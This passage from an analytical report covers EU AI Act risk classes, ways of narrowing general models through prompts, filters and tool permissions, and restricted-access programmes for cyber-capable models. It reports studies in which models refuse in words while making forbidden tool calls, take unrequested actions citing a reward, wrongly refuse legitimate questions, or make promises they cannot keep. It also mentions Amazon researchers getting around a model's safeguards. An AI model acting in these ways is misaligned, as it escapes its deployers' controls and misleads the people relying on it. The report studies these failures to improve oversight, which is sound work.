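Providers of models with systemic risk can follow the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories agree to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software that others will build the model into and the computing power it will have when it runs. They also report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on how people have used the model and how they expect it to be used. These commitments are the closest EU law comes to having developers specify a target operational domain.

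Developers collect this information to look for a few very severe harms, mainly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and large-scale manipulation. Other parts of the chapter deal with the company's own organisation, such as the requirement to settle who oversees, owns and monitors risks and who checks the work, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes. A developer might foresee that thousands of employers will rank job applicants with its model, but it wouldn't have to examine their shortlists unless the problem became large enough to count as systemic.

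### An employer ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose chat assistant with instructions that exclude recruitment. A haulage firm with 400 applications for a dispatcher job connects the assistant to its files and has it rank the applicants.

Under Article 3(12), recruitment is outside the assistant's intended purpose, provided the seller's other materials are consistent with its instructions. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an exclusion in the terms of service would not count if the seller's examples or marketing promoted the excluded use. If the seller's website showed a recruiter pasting in CVs, the assistant would have been high-risk before the haulage firm bought it, and the seller would be responsible.

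The draft also covers a seller that doesn't mention recruitment. If the seller presents its assistant as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the assistant's intended purpose includes those uses. An operational design domain would leave them out until someone had tested them.

Article 6 then determines the class of the new use. Annex III lists recruitment, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example. Article 6(3) exempts some minor uses, such as preparing material for a decision that someone else makes. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and a program that ranks applicants by their CVs normally does.

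Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk is responsible for it as its provider. The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* expressly includes general-purpose systems. The haulage firm is therefore now the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, while the assistant stays in its old class for the seller's other customers.

Schnurr (2026) discusses a very similar case in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, an issue paper for a think tank whose supporters include Apple and Microsoft. He points out that the trigger is the change of purpose, since nobody has altered the technology. The developer of the model inside the assistant remains responsible for that model under the rules for models, because the provider of a system and the provider of a model can be different companies, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains.

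The firm's use stays in the high-risk class even if a manager approves each shortlist. Under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not change what a system is for, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

The class is less clear if the firm's staff rank the applicants themselves and use the assistant only to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills and degrees. Schnurr is unsure whether this changes the intended purpose, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers of high-risk systems. But a summary can decide the outcome. If it omits an applicant's ten years in a control room, a manager who reads only the summary will rank her too low.

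Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to cases where an AI agent performs a high-risk task but nobody has decided to use it for that purpose. For example, a manager might tell an agent to fill a vacancy, and the agent might rank the applicants as one of its steps.

Articles 6 and 25 will apply to recruitment only from 2 December 2027, so a firm that ranks applicants today is not yet the provider of a high-risk system. The amended Act also exempts systems already in service on that date until somebody significantly changes their design. The haulage firm could start ranking applicants next year and, if it left the design alone, stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. A public authority doing the same would have to comply by 2 August 2030.

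### Whether a disclaimer should change the class

The main argument for letting a provider exclude a class of use is that the provider doesn't control what its customers do. The haulage firm knows the job and the applicants, and it decided to rank them by machine. The provider may have thousands of customers who connect through an API, and Schnurr doubts that it could monitor them all.

Without effective exclusions, almost every general assistant would also be high-risk, because almost every one can rank CVs. Its provider would have to assess it for hiring, exam marking, credit and the other listed uses before selling it even to a novelist. The high-risk class would no longer separate dangerous uses from harmless ones. A company may also have an honest reason for an exclusion. If it has never tested its assistant on CVs, it ought to be able to tell customers not to use it for them.

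On the other hand, a provider can add a one-sentence disclaimer and still earn money from employers who ignore it. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) bases the division of duties on principles including control, foreseeability and benefit. In the recruitment case, these principles point to different companies, because the haulage firm has control but the seller could easily foresee the use and profits from it.

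Excluding a use also gives a provider less reason to consider what happens when people ignore the exclusion. Providers of high-risk systems must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but because Article 3(13) defines misuse as use outside the intended purpose, foreseeable misuse alone does not normally make a system high-risk. A provider that has kept its assistant out of the high-risk class therefore does not have that duty.

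Exclusions also reduce the help that the employer gets. Since the July amendments, once Article 25 applies, the original provider has had to tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing. Neither duty applies if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider that excluded recruitment because its tests went badly would not have to share the results. Schnurr notes that another paragraph of Article 25 requires companies that supply parts of a high-risk system to agree in writing on what information they will share, with no exception for disclaimers. It is unclear which paragraph prevails.

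The draft guidelines address disclaimers that a company's own advertising contradicts, but they may also favour companies that ban a use outright over those that allow it with safeguards. Anthropic lets its customers rank job applicants with Claude if a qualified person reviews the result. Because this policy doesn't exclude recruitment and human review doesn't change the risk class, Claude's apps could be high-risk under the draft's wording. A competitor could avoid this by forbidding recruitment in all its materials, even if it never checked whether customers complied. The draft isn't binding and may change. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

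The prohibition that began to apply on 2 December is stricter. It covers systems built to make sexual images of someone without consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems built for other purposes if their design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A provider can't avoid the prohibition just by forbidding such images in its terms.

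The same approach would be harder to apply to recruitment. Software can recognise a nude image fairly well, and it could recognise a batch of CVs sent with a job description. But it would have trouble telling an employer choosing staff from a careers adviser teaching students how to write a CV. A reasonable compromise would be to let a consistent exclusion decide who counts as the provider, but still require the seller to disclose the failures it knows about.

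### Classes compared with an operating domain

Companies and authorities can't examine every use of AI closely. The Act's classes direct them to the uses where a mistake can deprive someone of a job, a loan or a university place. The list is also public, so the haulage firm could have looked up recruitment before it started.

The Act classifies a system by how much harm it could do, regardless of how well it works. A program that ranks CVs is high-risk whether it ranks them accurately or misreads every CV from Poland, while a spelling checker that is wrong half the time is in the lowest class. Like Khlaaf's list of application domains, Annex III names fields of use without specifying the conditions within them.

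Once a system is high-risk, its provider has to write instructions that describe its accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce it. The haulage firm would therefore have to establish these for its own use, although the assistant's seller never had to establish them for any use. The firm would also have little guidance on how to test. The European Parliament reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards that are supposed to supply the technical detail, and that by October 2026 they had published one, on quality management.

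The classes work better for products with a narrow purpose. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a system to rank candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The system has passed a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, for that purpose. The retailer later uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video. Anyone can compare the new use with the assessed one, and Schnurr expects the change to require a new assessment. A general-purpose assistant has no earlier assessment to compare a new use with.

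Using a system outside its intended purpose creates legal duties, but nothing detects the change or triggers a fallback. The Act doesn't seem to require the haulage firm to tell the seller about it, and the assistant would return the ranking whether or not the firm had done its paperwork.

The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses to it when new dangers appear. That is slow compared with closing a freeway to driverless cars. Even the new prohibition, which lawmakers treated as urgent, began to apply almost five months after its adoption. An addition also covers a whole kind of use, so it can't rule out only the conditions in which a particular model fails.

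The same request to the same model can fall into different classes. A parent's question about a painkiller is outside the high-risk class if it goes to a general assistant whose provider consistently excludes medical uses. The question would probably be high-risk in a pharmacy's app built to recommend doses, because EU law is likely to treat the app as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The stricter class would give the pharmacy more reason to test the answer, but the pharmacy would still have to find out for itself which questions the model gets wrong.

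## Narrowing a general model with system prompts, tool limits and specialised products

A pharmacy that has to find out for itself which questions its model gets wrong can reduce that work by limiting what the model does. It can tell the model to discuss only refills, screen the messages that go in and out, or connect the model to only a few functions of the pharmacy's software. All three narrow the product, but they differ in what enforces the limit.

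### What enforces each limit

A system prompt relies on the model to stay within the limit. A pharmacy, for example, might write "Discuss only prescription refills" in the prompt. Developers train models to follow such instructions, so the model usually complies, but nothing blocks its response when it doesn't.

A filter is a separate program that checks messages before they reach the model, or replies before they reach the customer. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes one for an archive of protein structures. Before the assistant looks anything up, a short call to a language model sorts each message as on or off topic. The filter lets through questions about depositing structures and data formats but not sales pitches or job applications. The assistant can't override the filter, but the filter can misclassify messages because it also relies on a language model.

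Tool permissions limit what a model can do, whatever it writes. A model only produces text, so to change a record or send an order it has to write a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, which the deployer's software carries out or rejects. The deployer chooses which tools the model can use, known as an allowlist, and can restrict each one further, for example to a single customer's records. If the software has no function for deleting records, the model can't delete them.

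### How well models stay on topic

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a system prompt alone keeps a model on topic. It tested 20 open-weight and six closed models with prompts written for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical appointment scheduler. Each prompt specified what the assistant could and couldn't do and gave it a stock reply for everything else.

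ChatGPT wrote 50 questions for each assistant that fit its job, and three people checked them. The off-topic questions were 3,351 factual multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions on many subjects. A language model also reworded each of these for every assistant, to look like part of that assistant's job without changing what was being asked. In an automatic check, about 98.6 percent of the reworded questions had kept their content.

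The table gives the errors for eight of the models in English.

| Model | On-topic, wrongly refused | Off-topic, wrongly accepted | Disguised off-topic, wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 92.1% | 22.0% |
| Mistral (24B) | 26.9% | 0.1% | 23.6% |
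| Qwen-3 (235B) | 1.0% | 0.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 30.3% | 95.8% |

Lei and colleagues combine these into one score, the harmonic mean of the share of on-topic questions accepted, *A*, and the average share of off-topic questions refused, *R*:

*score = 2AR/(A + R)*

For GPT-5, *A* is 99.05 and *R* is 80.9, the average of 98.38 and 63.35, so the score is 89.0. An assistant that refused everything or accepted everything would score zero. But a deployer needs the separate figures. GPT-4o mini refused more than a third of legitimate questions, which a bank would notice within a day, while GPT-5's errors were nearly all on disguised questions, which might go unnoticed for months.

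After the customer's message, the researchers added a sentence telling the model to return to its system prompt. Llama-3.3 then accepted 14.6 percent of the disguised questions, down from 95.8 percent, and still refused fewer than 2 percent of legitimate ones. But the same sentence made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43 percent of legitimate questions, up from 3 percent. A deployer that switches models therefore has to test its prompt again.

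Another experiment tested how the assistants behaved after a mistake. On Llama-3.3, the assistant for HR questions refused 99.6 percent of plain off-topic questions, but after it had answered one disguised question, it refused only 53 percent of those that followed. A self-driving car that leaves its operational design domain is supposed to start a fallback, whereas this assistant became more likely to answer further off-topic questions.

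Lei and colleagues argue that an agent that answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control". That seems too strong for a bank's assistant that answers a geology question. The result is still useful because it measures how often the instruction fails, and a pharmacy would rely on the same kind of instruction to stop its assistant from giving dosing advice.

Real requests are often only partly on topic. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company whose chatbot may describe its products but may not give personal medical advice. If a customer with diabetes asks about a lunch option, the chatbot should describe the food without giving medical advice. The researchers generated 30 companies with 882 rules between them, and wrote 900 requests that each involved at least two rules. For each request, they fixed in advance what the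 reply had to include and avoid.

Five models had error rates of 2.4 to 4.2 percent on single rules and 15.9 to 49.3 percent on the combined requests. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were tested on the full set. On the 364 requests where the chatbot had to answer one part and leave out another, error rates ranged from 13.2 percent for GPT-5.5 to 46.4 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Seven of the nine did worst when a condition had to be met first, such as confirming who the customer is before discussing an account. Often the model had the answer but gave it too early.

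These rates don't predict errors in ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose requests likely to cause trouble. When a model wrote the test requests directly from the rules, the error rate on two models was 4 percent, compared with 32 percent with the full method. But the automatic judge missed about 30 percent of the errors that people found, so the published rates are probably too low for the requests tested. Combined requests are common. Of 1,000 real cases from deployed chatbots, 47.6 percent involved more than one rule, and these went wrong about three times as often as the rest. Liu and colleagues also put 30 combined requests to each of three public chatbots, run by the cities of Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, and judged 44 of the 90 answers wrong.

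### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model that refuses a request in conversation may still carry it out with its tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models with simulated tools in six regulated fields, using requests that the rules forbade. In a pharmaceutical test, one model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols, but in the same exchange it requested the patient records and exported a document.

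The researchers tested three versions of the system prompt. One told the model to check before every tool call that the action was authorised, but there were still 219 cases in which a model refused in words while making the forbidden call. The share of runs without a forbidden call differed between the best and worst prompts by 21 percentage points for the model least sensitive to the wording and by 57 for the most sensitive. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced the information leaked by all six models, but the models attempted the calls just as often.

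*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found a similar result with 2,304 prompts. Refusal rates in chat poorly predicted what models did with tools. In the worst cases, models acted differently with tools on 66 percent of the requests they had refused in chat. A pharmacy that tests its agent only in chat could therefore overestimate the agent's safety.

Permissions are much better at limiting actions. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) exposed five models to hostile content and recorded what each chose to do next. It then replayed each choice under several sets of permissions, so that any difference in the outcome came from the permissions alone. The models chose an action outside their task in 2,054 of 6,393 decisions. Broad permissions allowed 1,649 harmful actions, while permissions limited to the task allowed none.

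A deployer still has to set those permissions narrowly. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studied oversteps, which are actions that an agent's permissions allow but its assigned task does not. In one simulation, agents competed for a reward while releasing software. In 88 percent of the 396 oversteps, the agent cited the reward formula or its standing against its rival in its reasoning. In a comparison of settings that did and did not list the tempting action among the agent's options, agents took it only when it was listed.

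Instructions are still useful for limiting what an agent does within its permissions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which Claude Code took unrequested actions in 17.1 percent of runs when the prompt did not state the limits of the task, and in none when it did. Some models need enforced limits more than others. *AcademiClaw* (2026) scored how well agents kept to an assigned folder while doing students' tasks. Two Claude models scored 84 to 85 and GPT-5.4 scored 71, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 31.6, mostly because it opened files outside the folder.

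### A refill agent with three tools

Suppose the pharmacy builds an agent that only handles repeat prescriptions. Its three tools look up a customer's prescriptions, request a refill, and send a message to the pharmacist.

If a pharmacy chain has two million customers with four prescriptions each, and the agent's tools accept any customer's number, the agent can make two million different lookups and eight million refill requests. The chain can instead have its software fill in the logged-in customer's number. For a customer with four prescriptions, the agent then has six possible actions: one lookup, four refills and one message to the pharmacist. The software can also take the quantity from the prescription and reject a refill that is too early or has no repeats left. A tester can try all six actions in a few minutes.

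No such list exists for the agent's replies. The agent might correctly tell a customer that her refill will be ready on Tuesday. It might also tell her to take two tablets instead of one until then, promise to remind her tomorrow although it has no reminder tool, or help with her tax return. The table compares how each limit addresses these hazards.

| Hazard | System prompt | Filter on replies | Tool permissions |
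|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up another customer's prescriptions | Makes it less likely | May hide the result | Remove it |
| Orders a refill that the doctor hasn't authorised | Makes it less likely | No effect | Remove it |
| Orders the wrong one of the customer's own prescriptions | Makes it less likely | No effect | No effect |
| Claims to have ordered a refill when it hasn't | Makes it less likely | Removes it, if software compares each claim with the log | No effect |
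| Advises a double dose | Makes it less likely | Catches some cases | No effect |
| Doesn't alert the pharmacist when a customer mentions chest pain | Makes it less likely | Catches some cases | No effect |
| Helps with a tax return | Makes it less likely | Catches most cases | No effect |

Permitted actions can be dangerous in combination. If the doctor replaced a 5 mg tablet with a 10 mg one last week and nobody cancelled the old prescription, the agent can order both. Each order passes every check, and the customer may take 15 mg a day. The software would have to compare the two orders to catch this. The message tool is also hard to restrict, because the pharmacy can't list every text the agent might send. The agent might summarise a customer's "worst headache of my life" as "reports a headache", so the software should send the pharmacist her own words along with the summary.

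Models are making fewer false promises. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested whether models promise things they have no means of doing, such as remembering something for next time. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4 percent of its replies, compared with 45.9 percent for smaller open-weight models, although it also judged its own replies. When the researchers told it what its environment could and couldn't do, its rate fell to 1.7 percent. The pharmacy could benefit in much the same way by writing "You cannot set reminders" in the system prompt.

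The pharmacy can apply all five functions of an operating domain to the refill agent's actions. It lists the actions in advance, tests each one, and checks every call as it happens. It can send a rejected call to the pharmacist, and if refills start to go wrong, it can withdraw the refill tool and keep the lookup tool. The pharmacy can do little more than sample and filter what the agent says. It could restrict the agent to fixed sentences with gaps for the drug and the date, but then it would have little need for a language model. Some customers will also deliberately try to talk the agent past its limits, and this can work only on limits that depend on interpreting text.

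### MyCity

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised trusted information drawn from more than 2,000 of its web pages. In March 2024, the newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY tested it with ordinary questions. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the chatbot answered that employers could take their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in New York, with rare exceptions for the third.

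These questions were all on topic, so even a perfect topic filter would have let them through. Tool permissions wouldn't have helped either, because the harm would come from an owner believing the answer. Neither control would have stopped the Air Canada chatbot from giving a customer wrong information about bereavement refunds, which led to a lawsuit. Refund questions are well within an airline chatbot's scope, although Lei and colleagues mention the case as a warning about agents that leave their scope.

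*New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reports that the city kept the chatbot online and made its warnings more prominent. Visitors were now told to double-check answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. The warning was on the page around the chatbot, and evidently the chatbot's own instructions included no equivalent.

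Officials later improved some answers and apparently limited which questions the chatbot would take, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings, putting its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, 22 months after the newsrooms published their findings.

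The city could have removed housing and employment law from the chatbot in the first week, since software can recognise both subjects fairly well. But business owners mostly ask a city about those subjects, so the chatbot would have been of little use without them, just as a Waymo car would be if it had to avoid intersections. The city would have had to correct the answers or close the service.

### An election test and two interfaces

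Before the American midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had a consultancy ask seven chatbots real voters' questions. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. A third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

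Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web version.

The objection is reasonable in principle, because the same model can be part of two different products. When Anthropic tested its election safeguards with more than 600 prompts about the midterms, two Claude models searched the web 92 and 95 percent of the time. Developers who use the programming interface have to switch web search on. Without it, the model answers from training data that may be older than the registration deadlines. Companies made the same point when Proof News reported wrong election answers in an earlier test. Google and Meta said the consumer versions of their products would better reflect their work on accuracy, and Anthropic said its safeguards would reach its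 chatbot first.

But if the nonprofit's reply is right, the missing safeguards explain little of the error rate. The two sides could settle this by asking the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and publishing both sets of results. Anthropic's figure wouldn't settle it, because a model can search the web and still give the wrong deadline.

ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a separate test, supports the nonprofit's figure of 13.9 percent. It found that 12 percent of answers to general questions in English were inaccurate or outdated, and another 16 percent were incomplete or unclear.

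If the safeguards belong to the chat app, as Anthropic's defence implies, a local newspaper that builds a voting guide on the developer interface may get a model without them, and its readers won't know. An operating domain for the model would have to state which interface it covers and whether web search is on.

### Layers of protection

Deployers usually combine these limits and call them guardrails. The University of York white paper *AI Guardrails* (2024) asks whether that word is too simple and draws on safety engineering for more detailed ways to control risk, especially for general-purpose models. Chemical plants, for example, use layers of protection. A tank may have a controller that keeps the pressure steady, an alarm that alerts an operator, and a relief valve that opens automatically. Engineers estimate how often each layer fails when needed, and they count two layers as separate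 only if no single cause can disable both.

The same arithmetic works for the refill agent. Suppose the system prompt fails to prevent dosing advice in 10 percent of the conversations where a customer asks for it, and the filter would miss the advice in 5 percent of them. If the two failures are independent, advice gets through in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5 percent of these conversations. But both layers are language models, so unusual wording may cause both to fail. In the worst case, the filter misses only advice that the prompt has already failed to prevent, and advice gets through in 5 percent of these conversations, ten times as often. The pharmacy can't tell which figure is closer without testing both layers together.

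Tool permissions are a better second layer for actions because they work differently. Software that compares two customer numbers can't misread a sentence.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving agents a layer that checks an operating domain. In its example, a language model directs a care robot, and a caregiver asks the robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock and bring water if needed. The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules. The operational layer checks whether current conditions are inside the certified domain. It blocks the visit to room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor. The functional layer controls the robot's movements as it drives.

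The operational layer also sets an "autonomy envelope", which defines how independently the agent may act, which tools it may use, and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. The envelope has to shrink when conditions get worse, and outside the domain a person takes over or the system restricts the plan. Of the current proposals, this is the closest to what a driverless car does.

Each layer's guarantee holds with a stated probability. The three layers cover different hazards, so the robot is safe only if all three guarantees hold, and their failure probabilities add rather than multiply. If each guarantee holds 99 percent of the time, the whole system is safe at least 97 percent of the time, even in the worst case, when the failures never coincide.

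Bensalem and colleagues claim that no single guardrail could do this work, because the facts each layer needs become available at different times. For example, nobody can check the light in the corridor before the robot observes it. The point about timing is sound, but the claim that three layers are strictly necessary is partly a matter of definition, because they would count one program that ran all three checks in turn as three layers hidden in one component.

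For the refill agent, the operational layer could check that the customer has logged in, the stock system is responding and a pharmacist is on duty. At night, when there is no pharmacist, it could withdraw the refill tool but keep the lookup available. Software can check these conditions reliably, but they describe the setting of the conversation and don't show how hard the customer's dosing question is. The proposal is still a sketch. Its open problems include how to estimate the probabilities from runs that aren't independent and what happens to the guarantees as conditions drift.

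### A product with one intended use

A single-purpose medical product can have a domain that covers what it tells people as well as what it does. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018. A clinic takes the photographs, and the software returns one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or test again in twelve months. If the images aren't good enough, it returns no result.

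Its intended use covers adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it specifies the camera. It excludes pregnant patients because the disease can progress very quickly during pregnancy. Each part of that statement determined some of the evidence. Because the product is for primary care, the company tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Because it is meant to detect disease that is "more than mild", specialists had to grade each patient's eyes separately for comparison. The software detected 87.4 percent of the patients with that level of disease and correctly cleared 89.5 percent of those without it. The targets, set before the trial, were 85 and 82.5 percent.

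Keeping the software within its domain still depends partly on people. It can reject a blurred photograph, but it can't detect pregnancy, so the clinic's staff have to ask.

IDx-DR was never a general-purpose model. A company could build a similar-looking product by giving a general-purpose model a system prompt that says to discuss only diabetic eye disease, but it would need its own trial, with the same kinds of patients and cameras. It would also have to decide how much of the trial to repeat each time the developer replaced the model. A conversational product would be even harder to test, because it has no short list of results to compare with a specialist's grading. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, warn that general-purpose models, which companies are already putting into clinical chat assistants, can be more complex than established assurance methods were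 designed for.

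## Restricting who may use a model

IDx-DR is easy to vouch for because it does very little. A developer that wants to keep all of a model's abilities can instead limit who can use it. Companies have tried this most in computer security, where the wording of a request rarely reveals its purpose. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang might both ask a model to find a way into the same server software. According to SecurityBrief UK, OpenAI ties access to a combination of identity, track record and operational safeguards.

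Restricting who may use a model takes less foresight than writing an operating domain, because a developer that can decide whom to trust with the model doesn't have to list what people may do with it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It is a general-purpose model, but it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. One flaw it found had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had no plans for a general release. It gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners and other organisations were to use it for defensive work, such as scanning their own code and testing their systems by trying to break into them.

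On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies, provided they met its security requirements. It did not release the model generally because, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that needed safeguards that were both strong and precise, and as far as Anthropic knew, no developer had them.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview, but has stronger safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block ambiguous security requests and many that were probably harmless, so defenders who needed the blocked abilities still had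 to get approval.

In August Anthropic also widened access by letting more customers receive results from Mythos 5 without being able to prompt it. A business can have the model scan code the business owns and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is riskier because a malicious user can steer the model.

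Since 6 October, security workers have been able to apply for one of three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

| Tier | Who may apply | Permitted work | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-ins, writing attack code | Up to 75 |
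| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Up to 25 |

An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration number and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, it must also provide evidence of this work, such as an accreditation or a redacted test report, and attest that it carries out background checks. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access, and the Project Glasswing partners are moving to that tier.

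Some activities remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and anything with "stated malicious intent". Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, but some customers are exempt. Approval covers only security, so the ordinary safeguards still apply when a member asks about dangerous biology.

### OpenAI's programmes for security and biology

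OpenAI started its security programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who could prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Users approved for Blue get the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that screen security requests. Users approved for Red can also use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work and to refuse less often.

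OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares Sol, with and without its filters, to GPT-5.6-Cyber on requests for advanced work, such as getting past a login check. Sol completed 1.5 percent of the requests with its filters and 2.0 percent without them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent. Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests because Sol's training led it to refuse.

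According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals have to pass a government ID check and sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI can withdraw approval from anyone who no longer has a qualifying key on their account, though they can still use ordinary ChatGPT. The company also monitors use and has members attest that their work is authorised.

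OpenAI widened access in August by letting companies such as IBM and Cisco build its models into security products (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). In November, it again started with a small group when it released GPT-6 Cyber (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026). Customers with Daybreak Red need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, and they can reach it through the API only from approved network addresses.

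In April 2026, OpenAI made its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, available to qualified business customers in the United States. According to The Decoder, customers had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have their own controls against abuse, and limit access to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI thus left part of the monitoring to the customer. The drug companies Amgen and Moderna were among the first customers, and could use the model to analyse proteins, plan experiments and find out why a laboratory procedure had failed.

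The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI later widened access to the biology model to selected developers and government partners working on pandemic preparedness, and that it covers their costs. A separate tier serves biologists who need only OpenAI's mainline models. In OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants describe their organisation and what they propose to do. Here the customer describes the intended use, whereas a car's safety case includes a description of the road conditions it covers.

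### The government's part

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that brought the government into these decisions. Officials were to develop a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government such a model up to 30 days before they release it "to other trusted partners", and to pick those partners together with officials. The 30 days come before this restricted release, which may be months before a public one. That section of the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence.

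Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power, export controls, to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

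The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. White House adviser David Sacks said he hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would go "back into general release" as soon as possible (InfoQ, 2026).

Anthropic replied that the Amazon report showed nothing unusual. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

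The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic made security commitments, including early government access to new models. Both models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Barring foreigners would have left part of the risk in place, because a method of getting around safeguards works equally well for an American. Nobody could check in operation whether the restriction was being met, just as Waymo's cars failed to recognise closed lanes. California could remove freeways from Waymo's domain and leave the streets, but Anthropic could not safely switch off just part of its service.

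OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October 2026, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result of both cases as a licensing system in practice, despite the wording of the June order. That seems a fair description of the effect on the companies, though a real licensing law would tell them what they had to prove and how to appeal.

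### Screening a million applicants

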